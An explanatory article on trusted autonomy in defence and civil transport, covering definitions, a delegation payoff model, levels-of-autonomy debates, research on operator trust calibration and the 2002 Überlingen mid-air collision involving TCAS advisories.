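# Trusted autonomy in defence and civil transport: its meaning, its milestones and how trust has been earned

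## What the term means and where it came from

Trusted autonomy means that people delegate a consequential task to a machine that decides how to do it, and have grounds to rely on that machine. The task might be landing an aircraft, carrying passengers across a city, taking a ship through a strait or hunting for mines. Computer scientists coined the phrase in 2002 for software agents on the internet. Defence laboratories, aerospace engineers and manufacturers have since adopted it, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Some writers use it for a relationship in which one party accepts risk by relying on another, while engineers more often use it for a machine with demonstrated performance.

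Under either meaning, a machine that chooses how to do a job will sometimes do something nobody specified beforehand, so the people who depend on it need a reason other than its specification to expect it to behave well. That reason can come from operators' experience with the machine, proof about its design, equipment that keeps it within limits while it runs, a regulator who widens its permissions in stages, or rules that reserve certain decisions for a person.

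### Basic vocabulary

Automation means that a machine carries out a task by steps fixed in advance, whereas autonomy means that it chooses, within set limits, how to reach a goal in conditions its designers could not fully foresee. An airport train that shuttles between two terminals is automated. A rover that crosses an unfamiliar field to reach one of those terminals, steering around obstacles, is autonomous.

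Writers distinguish automation from autonomy in different ways. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, calls a system automated if its rules allow no deviation, and autonomous if it can put together several courses of action and select among them. Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018), in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, base the distinction on the environment, with fairly simple automation being enough where nothing is uncertain and only an uncertain environment calling for autonomy. The two tests can give different results. A program that plans delivery routes on a fixed map with no traffic would be autonomous by the first test, because it composes and selects its own plans, but its task would not call for autonomy by the second, because it involves no uncertainty.

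A single vehicle usually combines automation and autonomy. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), explains this by comparing layers of software to army ranks. The top layer, the general, sets goals. The middle layer, the lieutenant, turns those goals into routes. The bottom layer, the private, keeps the vehicle on its route, and most people would call that layer automated. Asking which decisions a machine makes is therefore more informative than asking whether it is autonomous.

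Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another person or a machine. A system's trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. Trust and trustworthiness can differ, so people may rely on a machine more than it merits, which is called misuse, or less than it merits, which is called disuse. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand.

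The amount of trust in a transaction also depends on the stakes. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) points out that someone who thinks a partner highly trustworthy may still hand over only a trivial job, which involves little trust. *Trusted Autonomy* (Wheeler, 2015), a technical report from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, uses simpler definitions. It defines trustworthiness as how well a system performs a stated task without the operator stepping in, and trust as the operator's perception of what the system can do. These definitions are easier to measure, but they leave out exposure to harm, which may lead a pilot who rates an autopilot as excellent to decline to use it close to the ground.

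Assurance also differs from certification. Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system will meet its safety requirements. Engineers often set it out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a design meets the rules that apply to it. A new kind of machine may have good evidence of safety but no certificate, because nobody has yet written rules that fit it. A certificate is also only as informative as the rules, which regulators mostly wrote for older kinds of machine. AIAA separates two activities that feed into both: verification, which checks whether the engineers built the system correctly, and validation, which checks whether they built the right system for its use.

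The remaining distinction is between a human in the loop, who must approve each action, and a human on the loop, who supervises and can stop the machine. The Defense Science Board used these phrases in 2016 to explain the categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It saw an advantage in having a human on the loop, who can also permit an action outside the designed limits when an opportunity arises. Such supervision lets one person direct more machines, but a well-documented weakness, which the board's study describes, is that a person busy with something else cannot suddenly take control and diagnose a complex fault that the automation was handling a moment earlier.

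### From internet agents to defence research

Abbass and colleagues trace the phrase to Huhns and Buell, who wrote in 2002 about internet agents, programs that act on someone's behalf and deal with other such programs. Huhns and Buell treated trusted autonomy as another name for trustworthy systems. They held that trust in a system of agents requires a description abstract enough for the agents to understand one another, a way of managing their dealings, and openness about each agent's ethics. They also saw difficulties in judging other agents. For example, a shopping agent that receives a price from an unknown seller has to judge whether the price is believable (credibility) and whether the seller is reliable (reputation).

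The defence use of the phrase is nearly as old. Wheeler records that a forecasting group within Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group established a Trusted Autonomy programme in 2007, with early studies on robots for hazardous environments and on very small machines. In September 2015 he defined trusted autonomy as a field of research that aims to reduce how much operators must intervene and oversee. The word "trusted" adds little to this definition, since trust is whatever allows an operator to supervise less. Wheeler also wanted a definition compatible with the law, which makes little distinction between automated and autonomous machines and holds neither responsible.

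Three months later, Abbass and colleagues published a very different account. They objected that Huhns and Buell had confined the idea to internet agents and had assumed that a computer can calculate trust. Their formal definition describes trusted autonomy as a situation in which an autonomous agent willingly makes itself vulnerable by delegating a task to another autonomous agent, or to itself. A less formal version adds that the recipient must be willing to accept the task and perform it autonomously. The delegation must be deliberate and create real vulnerability. The recipient must at least be able to evaluate the task, accept or reject it, and communicate whether it can perform it.

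The most demanding requirement is that the machine must be able to refuse a task. An autopilot that engages whenever the pilot presses the button, whatever the state of the aircraft, does not meet it, however well it flies. A driving system that will not switch on outside the roads and weather it was designed for meets it in a crude form. The requirement is useful in practice because a machine that can decline a task warns its operator before anything has gone wrong.

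The 2018 book developed this idea further. Two of its three editors, Scholz and Reid, worked at the same Australian defence agency as Wheeler, so the two usages developed close together. In their introduction, Abbass and colleagues argue that trust between people and autonomous machines must go both ways, and that researchers should study how a machine could evaluate the people it works with. They also highlight a chapter on "rebellion", its term for a system refusing a goal that would break a critical condition, such as the legality of an action. According to the introduction, the later chapters mostly treat trustworthiness as necessary but not sufficient for people to trust a machine. That is sound advice but wrong as a description of how people behave, because misuse means trusting machines that are not trustworthy.

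Most defence bodies and companies use the engineering sense. The Defense Science Board's 2016 study, which called trust the core issue for wider military adoption, set designers two tasks. They must establish trustworthiness at design time, so that the system performs the missions it was built for. They must also give people the means to tell, at run time, whether the system is still working within its competence, and to act if it is not. The choice of sense affects what counts as evidence. Test results and design analysis can show that a machine performs, but showing that people rely on it to the right degree also requires evidence about the people, which bench testing cannot provide.

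### The trust game

Abbass and colleagues modelled delegation as a game between a truster and a trustee. The truster either delegates a task or keeps it. If the truster delegates, the trustee either performs or defects. The table gives the payoffs, with the truster's first in each cell.

| | Trustee performs | Trustee defects |
|---|---|---|
| Truster delegates | G, Z | −R, W |
| Truster does not delegate | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

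In the game Abbass and colleagues use, the truster gains G or loses R, and the trustee gets Z for performing or W for defecting. They require that G be greater than zero and W greater than Z, so that the truster has a reason to delegate and the trustee has a reason to cheat. The truster's temptation to trust is G, and the trustee's temptation to defect is W − Z. They began with a simpler game in which one number set both temptations, but dropped it because neither temptation could change without the other.

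The payoffs lead to a break-even probability, which is an addition to their game and not a quotation from it. Suppose the truster believes that the trustee will perform with probability p. The expected payoff from delegating is

pG − (1 − p)R.

Keeping the task pays 0. Delegation therefore pays only if pG is greater than (1 − p)R, and rearranging gives

p > R/(G + R).

Suppose a warehouse robot saves a worker one minute when it fetches the right box and wastes two minutes when it fetches the wrong one. G is 1, R is 2 and the threshold is 2/3, so the robot is worth using if it succeeds more than about 67% of the time. Now suppose an automatic landing system also saves effort worth 1, but a crash does harm worth 1,000,000. The threshold becomes 1,000,000/1,000,001, or roughly 99.9999%, so the chance of failure must be below about one in a million.

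The figures are invented, but they show how much more evidence a high-stakes task requires. Eight correct fetches in a row are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the robot meets its threshold. The landing system would need about three million successful landings in a row, even if every landing were an independent trial under the same conditions. Few test programmes could run that many. For high-stakes tasks, the case for trust therefore has to draw on analysis of the design as well as a good record.

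The model needs care in two places when the trustee is a machine. First, keeping the task rarely pays exactly zero, because people fail too. If V is the expected payoff when a person does the job, the threshold becomes (R + V)/(G + R). If the pilot has lost consciousness and the aircraft will otherwise crash, V equals −R and the threshold drops to zero, because any chance of recovery is better than none. Second, a purely selfish trustee in a single round would always defect, since W exceeds Z, and it takes a promise or a reputation to change that. Present machines usually have no such temptation, so their p depends on their reliability, the conditions on the day and whether the designers foresaw those conditions.

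### Levels of autonomy and the case against them

Engineers have often tried to describe delegation with a numbered scale. In the best-known one, from the 1970s, Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, as Abbass and colleagues summarise it, the computer offers no help and the human does everything. At the highest, the computer selects and carries out the task and decides whether to tell the human. In the middle of the scale, the human is in the loop at level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, and on the loop at level 6, where the computer announces its action in time for the human to stop it.

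Road vehicles have their own scale, on which SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. A level 1 feature either steers or controls speed. At level 2 the car does both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the system drives by itself within its operational design domain (the places, weather, speeds and traffic it is designed for), but a person must take over on request. A level 4 system also has a limited domain, but it can bring the car to a safe state without a person's help. A level 5 system has no domain limits and can drive on any road that a human driver could manage.

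The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. The board had reviewed many department-funded studies and found them unhelpful to designers and in some respects harmful. It mainly objected that a scale directs attention to the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together. It added that a mission involves many simultaneous functions. An uncrewed aircraft may hold its course unaided while a person approves each use of its sensors, so it is at two levels at once, and both may change before it lands.

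The board also thought that people had misread Sheridan. His levels described how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time, but military planners had turned them into a development roadmap, in which each level was a harder milestone than the last and a vehicle stayed at one level for a whole mission. Programmes that followed such roadmaps added functions to the machine and neglected the tools that would let an operator check that it was doing the right thing. The resulting designs were brittle and needed extra staff to compensate. The board found that when commanders asked for far more surveillance coverage than the original plans for uncrewed aircraft had assumed, it was not uncommon for a single combat air patrol to need 170 people.

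The board proposed that designers look at a system in three ways instead of assigning it a level. The first is by user, from the operator of a single vehicle up to the mission commander. The second is by phase of the mission, because take-off, cruise and landing offer different opportunities for autonomy. The third is by trade-off, for example between performing best in expected conditions and coping with surprises, or between following a plan efficiently and noticing that it no longer fits. This takes more work than assigning a level, and the board presented it only as a starting point.

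The advice applies more to roadmaps than to scales themselves. Some of the criticism does not apply to the SAE levels, since each describes a driving feature while it is in use and states what the person must do. The rest still matters because a shuttle on one quiet campus road and a taxi service across a large city can both be level 4, although very different evidence would be needed to justify relying on them.

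The board called the effort spent on definitions a waste of time and money, and its own usage shows how hard it is to agree on one. In 2012 it counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, and traced the engineering use of the word to the spinning-ball governor on steam engines. Its 2016 study excludes systems bound by fixed rules, so under that definition a steam governor is automated, not autonomous.

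### Barriers to trust

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study listed six barriers to trust that can undo careful engineering when people and machines work in teams.

A machine's sensors differ from human senses, so it can work from a different picture of the scene than its human partners do, and a neural network may reach its answer in a way no person would. Machines also tend to lack awareness of themselves and their surroundings. Checking battery level or detecting ice on a wing is simple, but it is harder for a machine to detect that an adversary is feeding it false satellite-navigation signals, or that it has left the conditions its designers assumed.

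The study next names poor observability, predictability, directability and auditability. People need to see what the machine is doing, anticipate what it will do next, redirect or stop it, and recover its reasoning afterwards from a record that nobody can alter. Mismatched goals are another barrier. According to the board, many of the automation-related airline accidents of the 1990s happened when the crew had one goal, such as staying on the approach path, and the flight computer had another, such as breaking off the landing to go round again. Clumsy interfaces make these problems worse, because pointing and clicking is too slow when people have only seconds to act.

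The last barrier is learning. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Some learned components stay fixed once training ends, but the board was concerned about systems that keep changing in service, because the tests they passed may not cover their later behaviour. Better displays or operator training can reduce most of the other barriers, but continued learning weakens the test evidence on which trust is based.

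The board based the list on briefings and its members' judgement, and did not weight the items. The list explains why commercial success may not carry over to war. A warehouse robot works in a tidy building where nobody is trying to fool it, whereas the designers of a military system have to expect deception and attack. The board also warned that people misapply a system when they trust it too much or too little.

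### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Abbass and colleagues themselves object to applying the word "trust" to machines. In their view, to trust someone is to depend on an agent that understands what trust is and has the free will to honour or betray it. Present machines have neither that understanding nor free will, so a person who relies on one has confidence in its performance rather than trust. Abbass and colleagues point out that when a machine fails, people blame the manufacturer and do not regard the machine as a traitor. Wheeler raises a related doubt about the word "autonomy", since a programmed machine can only take the actions that its programming makes inevitable, and it is not obvious that this counts as autonomy.

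The usual reply is that operators' behaviour needs explaining whichever word one prefers. Abbass and colleagues themselves report two studies that support it. Jian and colleagues collected words that people associate with trust and distrust, and asked participants to rate how similar their meanings were. The ratings did not differ between relationships with people and with machines. This shows that people use the word in the same way in both settings, but not that the attitude behind it is the same.

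Dzindolet and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Participants who had no experience of an automated aid tended to assume that it was good, and relied on it even when their own judgement was better. After working with it, they relied on it too little, even when it outperformed them. Continuous feedback on how the aid's performance compared with their own eliminated this disuse. Reliance thus varied with what people believed about the machine as well as with how well it worked. Researchers therefore have to measure the operator's state of mind, whether they call it trust or confidence.

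The objection is still partly right about responsibility. Muir's model of trust in machines, which Abbass and colleagues also review, adds together three expectations: that the world will keep behaving in regular ways, that the trustee is technically competent, and that the trustee will meet its obligations to put the truster's interests first. The first two apply easily to a machine, but in practice the obligations pass to the designers, the manufacturer and the organisation that put the machine to work. Abbass and colleagues accept that their distinction is only a guiding principle, and that other researchers may treat reliance on machines as a form of trust. Treating it that way seems better for understanding operators, because willingness to be vulnerable is a state of the person who delegates and does not require the machine to have free will.

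### Current usage

Recent documents lean towards the engineering sense and use "trust" almost as a synonym for "assurance". The AIAA white paper uses the phrase "trustworthy and assured autonomy". It defines an autonomous aerospace system as one that achieves goals within delegated and bounded authority, with little or no outside control, though it concedes that any discussion of autonomy probably involves an argument over the definition. When it describes how people and machines build trust in operation, it means assurance that the system is behaving as everyone involved expects.

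Certification still involves a relationship between people. The white paper treats airworthiness as depending both on checking a design against a list of requirements and on confidence shared by the designer, the operator and the certifying authority, which they build by exchanging information over many rounds. How much evidence they need depends on the use. A small uncrewed aircraft can gain approval with less evidence than an airliner, and a military commander may accept losing a vehicle where a civil regulator never would.

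Companies use the phrase more freely. In an announcement carried by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, the avionics maker Honeywell Aerospace and Shield AI, which makes software that pilots aircraft, said that Honeywell will develop a "trusted autonomy software stack" on Shield AI's development kit. According to the announcement, software can already fly an aircraft, and the main difficulty is getting it certified and trusted by regulators and customers to fly without direct human control. Honeywell is to provide a certified foundation that soldiers, regulators and fleet operators could all trust, so that customers need not rebuild their confidence with every new system. In this usage, trust is something a supplier builds into a product and carries from one aircraft to the next. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, and the announcement includes no test results or regulator's findings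 on the planned software.

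## How operators come to rely on a machine

Operators form their trust in a machine mostly by using it and seeing what it does, whatever its supplier promises. Muir wrote in 1987 about how people calibrate their trust in machines. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people and organisations go wrong with automation, including misuse, disuse and abuse. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without considering how the operator will perform afterwards. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do, which can encourage both misuse and disuse.

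Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) drew the research together in a model that separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. A pilot's beliefs about an autopilot shape their trust in it, which helps form an intention to use it. Circumstances then determine whether the pilot acts on that intention, and the result changes the pilot's beliefs.

### How trust becomes calibrated

Operators form an attitude towards a machine before they first use it. This attitude comes from their general willingness to trust, their training, colleagues' stories and experience with similar machines. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) notes that many people begin by assuming that automation is perfect, so they lose more trust after its first error than they would after a colleague's. Trusting people are not necessarily careless. In an experiment that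 Lee and See review, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, against 18.7% for low scorers.

Experience of the machine's performance then revises this first attitude, though with a delay. Lee and Moray found that trust falls over time after a fault and recovers gradually afterwards, a pattern that a first-order differential equation can describe. The simplest equation of this kind is

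dT/dt = (C − T)/τ,

where T is the operator's trust, C is the level that the machine's current performance would justify, and τ is a time constant. If τ is 10 minutes, the operator closes about 63% of the gap between T and C in 10 minutes and 95% in half an hour. Lee and Moray's own time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on automation.

The simple equation does not account for some recurring findings. Muir and Moray found that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant error, probably because operators can compensate for an error they can anticipate. When a system starts out unreliable and then improves, people still trust and use it less than its later performance merits.

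Operators' trust also depends on what they understand about the system. Lee and See distinguish information about performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Muir expected operators to trust a machine first because they had seen it behave predictably, and later out of something like faith. She and Moray then observed the opposite order in operators who had read a description of the machine's purpose before using it. Lee and See concluded that trust has no fixed stages and depends on the information available at the time. Better information can also make trust more specific, so that a driver relies on lane-keeping on a dry motorway but not in snow.

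Whether operators rely on a machine depends on their self-confidence as well as their trust in it. They tend to take manual control when they trust themselves more than the machine, and they can misjudge both their own ability and the machine's. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, participants had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that reproduced their performance exactly. Workload, perceived risk and the effort of switching the system on also affect the decision, and an operator who trusts the automation may not have time to engage it.

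Finally, relying on a system gives the operator evidence about it. An operator who uses a reliable system sees it work and trusts it more, whereas one who leaves it off learns nothing new about it. Two people whose initial attitudes differ only slightly can therefore end up with one using the system constantly and the other never using it. The problem is worst for automation that carries out actions. An operator can see how well a system highlights possible targets without relying on it, but can judge an automatic pump controller only by letting it run the pump.

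### When reliance becomes inattention

High trust can sustain itself in the same way, because people check a trusted machine less often and so miss evidence against it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people doing several tasks often failed to notice when highly reliable automation went wrong. In another study, people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost every failure. Later experiments with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults gave the same result as the multitasking study, so neither inexperience nor an unrealistic failure rate explains it.

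Lee and See cite the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day. The crew had the authority to take over throughout but did not use it because they believed the system was working.

Operators who miss a failure have not necessarily trusted the machine too much. Moray has argued that checking rarely can be the best use of limited attention when failures are rare and checks take a lot of it. Even so, briefly returning a task to operators may help them notice failures. In a flight simulation, participants were substantially better at detecting later automation failures after they took back an engine-monitoring task for 10 minutes.

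### Why an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms

Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers have to trade false alarms against missed hazards, and often do so without considering how frequently the hazard occurs (the base rate).

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 would end in a collision, and a collision detector warns in 99% of those encounters and stays silent in 99% of the others. The table shows the expected results over a million encounters.

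| | Real hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, because safe encounters are so numerous that even a small error rate among them swamps the true warnings. In general, the probability that an alarm is real is

P = sb/[sb + f(1 − b)],

where b is the base rate, s is the share of hazards that trigger an alarm, and f is the share of safe encounters that do. For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms must be about as rare as detected hazards, which here means roughly one per 10,000 safe encounters. A designer can get closer to that by requiring stronger evidence before the system warns, but will then miss more hazards. If the stricter setting cuts f to one in 10,000 and s to 80%, about 44% of alarms are real, but the detector misses 20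 hazards in a million encounters instead of one.

Operators who hear mostly false alarms may stop responding. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls this the cry-wolf effect, and cites work by Sorkin and Woods in which a person and a detector together may outperform the person alone only if false alarms are relatively infrequent. In a study by Bliss and colleagues, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the delay. In a field study cited by Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot thought that pilots would probably switch a system off after a single mistake.

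Ignoring the alarms can still be a mistake. In the first example there are 101 false alarms for every real one, but responding is worthwhile because a collision is plainly worse than 101 unnecessary manoeuvres. A pilot who believes that 99% of the alarms are false is right about the detector but should respond to them anyway. Calibrated trust is therefore not enough to produce the right response, because the operator also has to weigh the consequences.

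### Misuse and disuse in the laboratory

In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues tested both misuse and disuse on a simple military task. They showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain photographed at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and asked them to judge whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students had an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time, and others worked without one. The probability of misuse was 0.27 and the probability of disuse was 0.13, and misuse was more common at every level of reliability.

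This seems to conflict with the same group's finding that people who had worked with an aid underused it. Perhaps people who cannot tell how well an aid is performing keep their favourable first assumption, while people who notice its errors but not their own come to trust it too little. Either way, people have no general bias towards too much or too little trust that a designer could simply offset.

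Reliability also affects whether an aid is worth using. *Performance, Trust, and Workload in an Automation-Aided Visual Search Task* (Monfort, 2017) cites earlier meta-analyses in which automation began to help rather than interfere at about 70% reliability. Monfort cautions that this figure averages very different studies, so it may not apply to a particular task.

### Army aviators and imperfect automation

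Students looking at slides do not represent aircrew well. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator completed four simulator trials of about five minutes, dividing attention between tracking a target, monitoring systems, handling communications and managing resources. Automation was available for all four tasks and was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

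The team measured trust with a questionnaire before the trials about each person's general tendency to trust automation, and with another questionnaire after each trial. It also logged when aviators switched the automation on unprompted (delegation), when they switched it on after an on-screen prompt (compliance), and how long they left it on (reliance).

Aviators who generally tended to trust automation also reported higher trust after a trial, but neither measure predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. The task and the workload had more influence on what they did. Aviators delegated tracking and resource management more often than the other two tasks, and they were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. They also kept the automation on for longer when they had chosen it themselves.

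The aviators' scores were 1.06 points higher for each additional 10% of task time they used the automation. They did not report a lower workload, perhaps because they continued to monitor it. Since they chose when to use the automation, this association does not prove that it caused the whole improvement.

More worryingly, the aviators used the 70% system about as much as the 90% one. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both may have seemed good enough, which would be reasonable if 70% is roughly where automation starts to help. The difference may also have been hard to notice, because each trial was short and the team created the difference by adjusting how quickly and closely the automation performed. With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use, but it still counts against using a questionnaire alone to predict how aircrew will behave.

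### Explaining a recommendation

If understanding improves calibration, a machine that explains its recommendations should help. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, tested this with 12 airline pilots at NASA, as part of the agency's research into flying airliners with smaller crews. Each pilot acted as a ground operator and had to divert six aircraft under time pressure in each of six scenarios. An automated planner recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft.

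The planner gave its recommendation in one of three forms. The baseline version included basic facts about the landing site but no explanation. A second version added the estimated chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, and a third also gave the reasons for that estimate. The best available option had a success probability of at least 80% for half of the aircraft and between 40% and 65% for the others.

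Trust ratings were lowest with the baseline version and highest with the full explanation. Pilots verified the baseline recommendations 62% to 65% of the time by looking up weather reports or approach charts, but verified the other two kinds only 28% to 44% of the time. For low-risk aircraft, they explored alternatives in 74% of cases with the baseline version and in about 38% with the others. For high-risk aircraft, the share stayed above 70% in every version, which suggests that pilots believed the planner's estimate of danger but were not convinced that it had found the best way out.

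Sadler and colleagues conclude that transparency also increased agreement with the planner, but their test of that effect was not statistically significant. Pilots checked about as much when they saw only a probability as when they also saw the reasons, so the reasons added little to the effect on checking.

The experiment shows that transparency can raise trust, but not that it improves calibration. No recommendation had a better alternative by the planner's own risk calculation, so pilots who checked less lost nothing. A stronger test would include some bad recommendations and measure whether the explanations helped pilots reject them.

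### What pilots say about AI

Surveys can reach more pilots, but they measure only stated attitudes. For *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*, Miller, Holley and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 pilots online between November 2024 and August 2025. About 52% said they trusted AI to assist with pilot tasks, 29% were neutral and 19% did not trust it. Only 17% would trust an AI agent's decision as much as a human's, and 93% thought it important to be able to override AI and stay informed.

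In the study by Miller and colleagues, about 35% of pilots were confident that AI could make accurate and timely decisions, and about 33% were confident in its safety and reliability. The paper's headline figures of 73% and 71% are too favourable because they count neutral answers as agreement.

The survey also leaves unclear which machines the pilots had in mind. Its introduction gave an established terrain-warning system as an example of simple AI, but several questions were about AI agents that make decisions. About 39% of respondents did not agree that they saw a clear distinction between automation and AI. The results are better evidence of what pilots want from future systems, especially the power to override them, than of how they would use any particular system.

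### Comparing measures of trust

Questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signs often disagree because they measure different things. A questionnaire records an attitude, while time spent relying on a machine also reflects workload, self-confidence and how easy the machine is to switch on. Lee and See's model therefore predicts that trust and reliance will sometimes diverge, as they did among the Army aviators. In the NASA study, higher trust accompanied less checking, but that experiment compared versions of a system, not individuals. A design change can shift both measures even if a pilot's trust score is a poor guide to that pilot's behaviour.

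Physiological signs can be recorded continuously without interrupting the task, but their meaning is less certain. Ranes and colleagues recorded heart activity and eye movements but left them out of their analysis, explaining that the physiological measures suitable for aviation reflect arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. A pilot's heart may race because the automation seems unreliable or because the weather is bad.

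None of these measures shows calibration by itself. Leaving a system on for 80% of a flight may be sensible or reckless, depending on when it was working well. A researcher has to compare the operator's choices with whether the machine was right at the time, counting both the errors operators accepted and the correct actions they overrode. Researchers could do this in the camouflage experiments because they knew which slides contained a soldier. The comparison is much harder in real operations, where often nobody knows what would have happened if the operator had chosen differently.

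### Trust readiness levels for space systems

Hobbs and colleagues have proposed a way to make operators' trust part of a system's development. NASA already rates the maturity of technologies on nine readiness levels. The proposal gives autonomous space systems two scores, one for technical readiness and one for trust, which the table summarises. It came out of a partnership between the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office.

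| Trust level | Who judges the system | What they must find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designer | The concept performs acceptably |
| 2 | Designer | Its performance on the task is understandable |
| 3 | Tester | Its performance is acceptable and understandable |
| 4 | Tester | The same across several conditions, including ones that could cause errors |
| 5 | Operator | Acceptable and understandable in simulation |
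| 6 | Operator | The same in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Operator | The same in the operational environment |
| 8 | Operator | The same across several conditions, including ones known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators | Universal acceptance and understanding across those conditions |

High trust in a system with low technical readiness indicates over-confidence, and the reverse indicates under-confidence. The scale's main advantage is that it requires operators to see the system in conditions where it is likely to fail, so they can learn its limits as well as its strengths.

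However, the scale is an incomplete measure of calibrated trust. Greater acceptance counts as progress, although operators sometimes ought to reject a system, and the scale does not require anyone to measure whether operators rely on the system at the right times. Ranes and colleagues' results suggest that an operator's stated acceptance could be a poor guide to later use. Requiring universal acceptance is also demanding, since a single well-informed sceptic could keep a system below level 9. Hobbs and colleagues present the criteria as a starting point that needs further research.

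Operators can also gain experience without taking the full risk. Software can first propose what it would do while people decide whether to act on it. Operators of AEGIS, which plans science observations, let it carry out more and more of the planning steps before they allowed it to make an observation itself. The European Space Agency's team similarly tested a rover in Chile's Atacama Desert over several days, giving it more complex tasks as it performed as expected. This approach lets people learn about automation they might otherwise never switch on, provided that the task leaves enough time for a person to review each proposal.

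## Systems that take control in an emergency

A pilot about to hit another aircraft or a mountainside has only seconds to review a machine's proposal. On airliners, a collision avoidance system works out an escape manoeuvre and the crew flies it. On some fighters, the system also flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

### Collision advisories on airliners

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and alerts the crew in two stages. A traffic advisory prompts the crew to look for another aircraft and prepare. A resolution advisory instructs them to avoid it, typically by climbing or descending. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their resolution advisories so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

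*Operation of ACAS Equipment* (2003), from the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), forbids pilots to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone, partly because ACAS measures the other aircraft's bearing with limited accuracy. But a resolution advisory requires immediate action. IATA, the airlines' trade association, advises crews to disengage the autopilot and follow the resolution advisory smoothly and promptly.

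On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, controlled from Zurich. One was a Tupolev Tu-154M taking 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute of both flights from the flight recorders and radio traffic. The table draws on its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

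| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS advisory to climb | TCAS advisory to descend |
| 21:34:58 | | Crew starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advisory to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
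| 21:35:24 | TCAS advisory to climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev crew had already begun to descend when the TCAS advisory to climb sounded. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out the advisory, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Seven seconds after the advisory, the controller repeated his instruction to descend. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was on their left.

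Either source of instructions would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed, the Boeing would have passed below. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the machine. Each crew's trust could be reasonable, but whether it was safe depended on which source the other crew trusted.

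BFU identified two immediate causes: air traffic control noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew kept descending against the TCAS advisory. It also found faults in the wider system. The Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated a single controller working at quiet times of night while a colleague rested. The rules and instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's pilots had all taken TCAS training in 2000, but none had done simulator training in which a crew rehearses a realistic flight together.

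### Giving the advisory precedence

Guidance on such conflicts existed before the accident, but it left room for both crews' decisions. ICAO (2002) noted that its 1997 training guidance already advised pilots to follow a resolution advisory over a controller's conflicting instruction. In the United States, a 1995 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances*, allowed pilots to depart from a clearance to follow a resolution advisory. However, ICAO's procedures also left pilots free to use their best judgement. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, each crew was following its own country's procedures and neither had departed from ICAO's standards.

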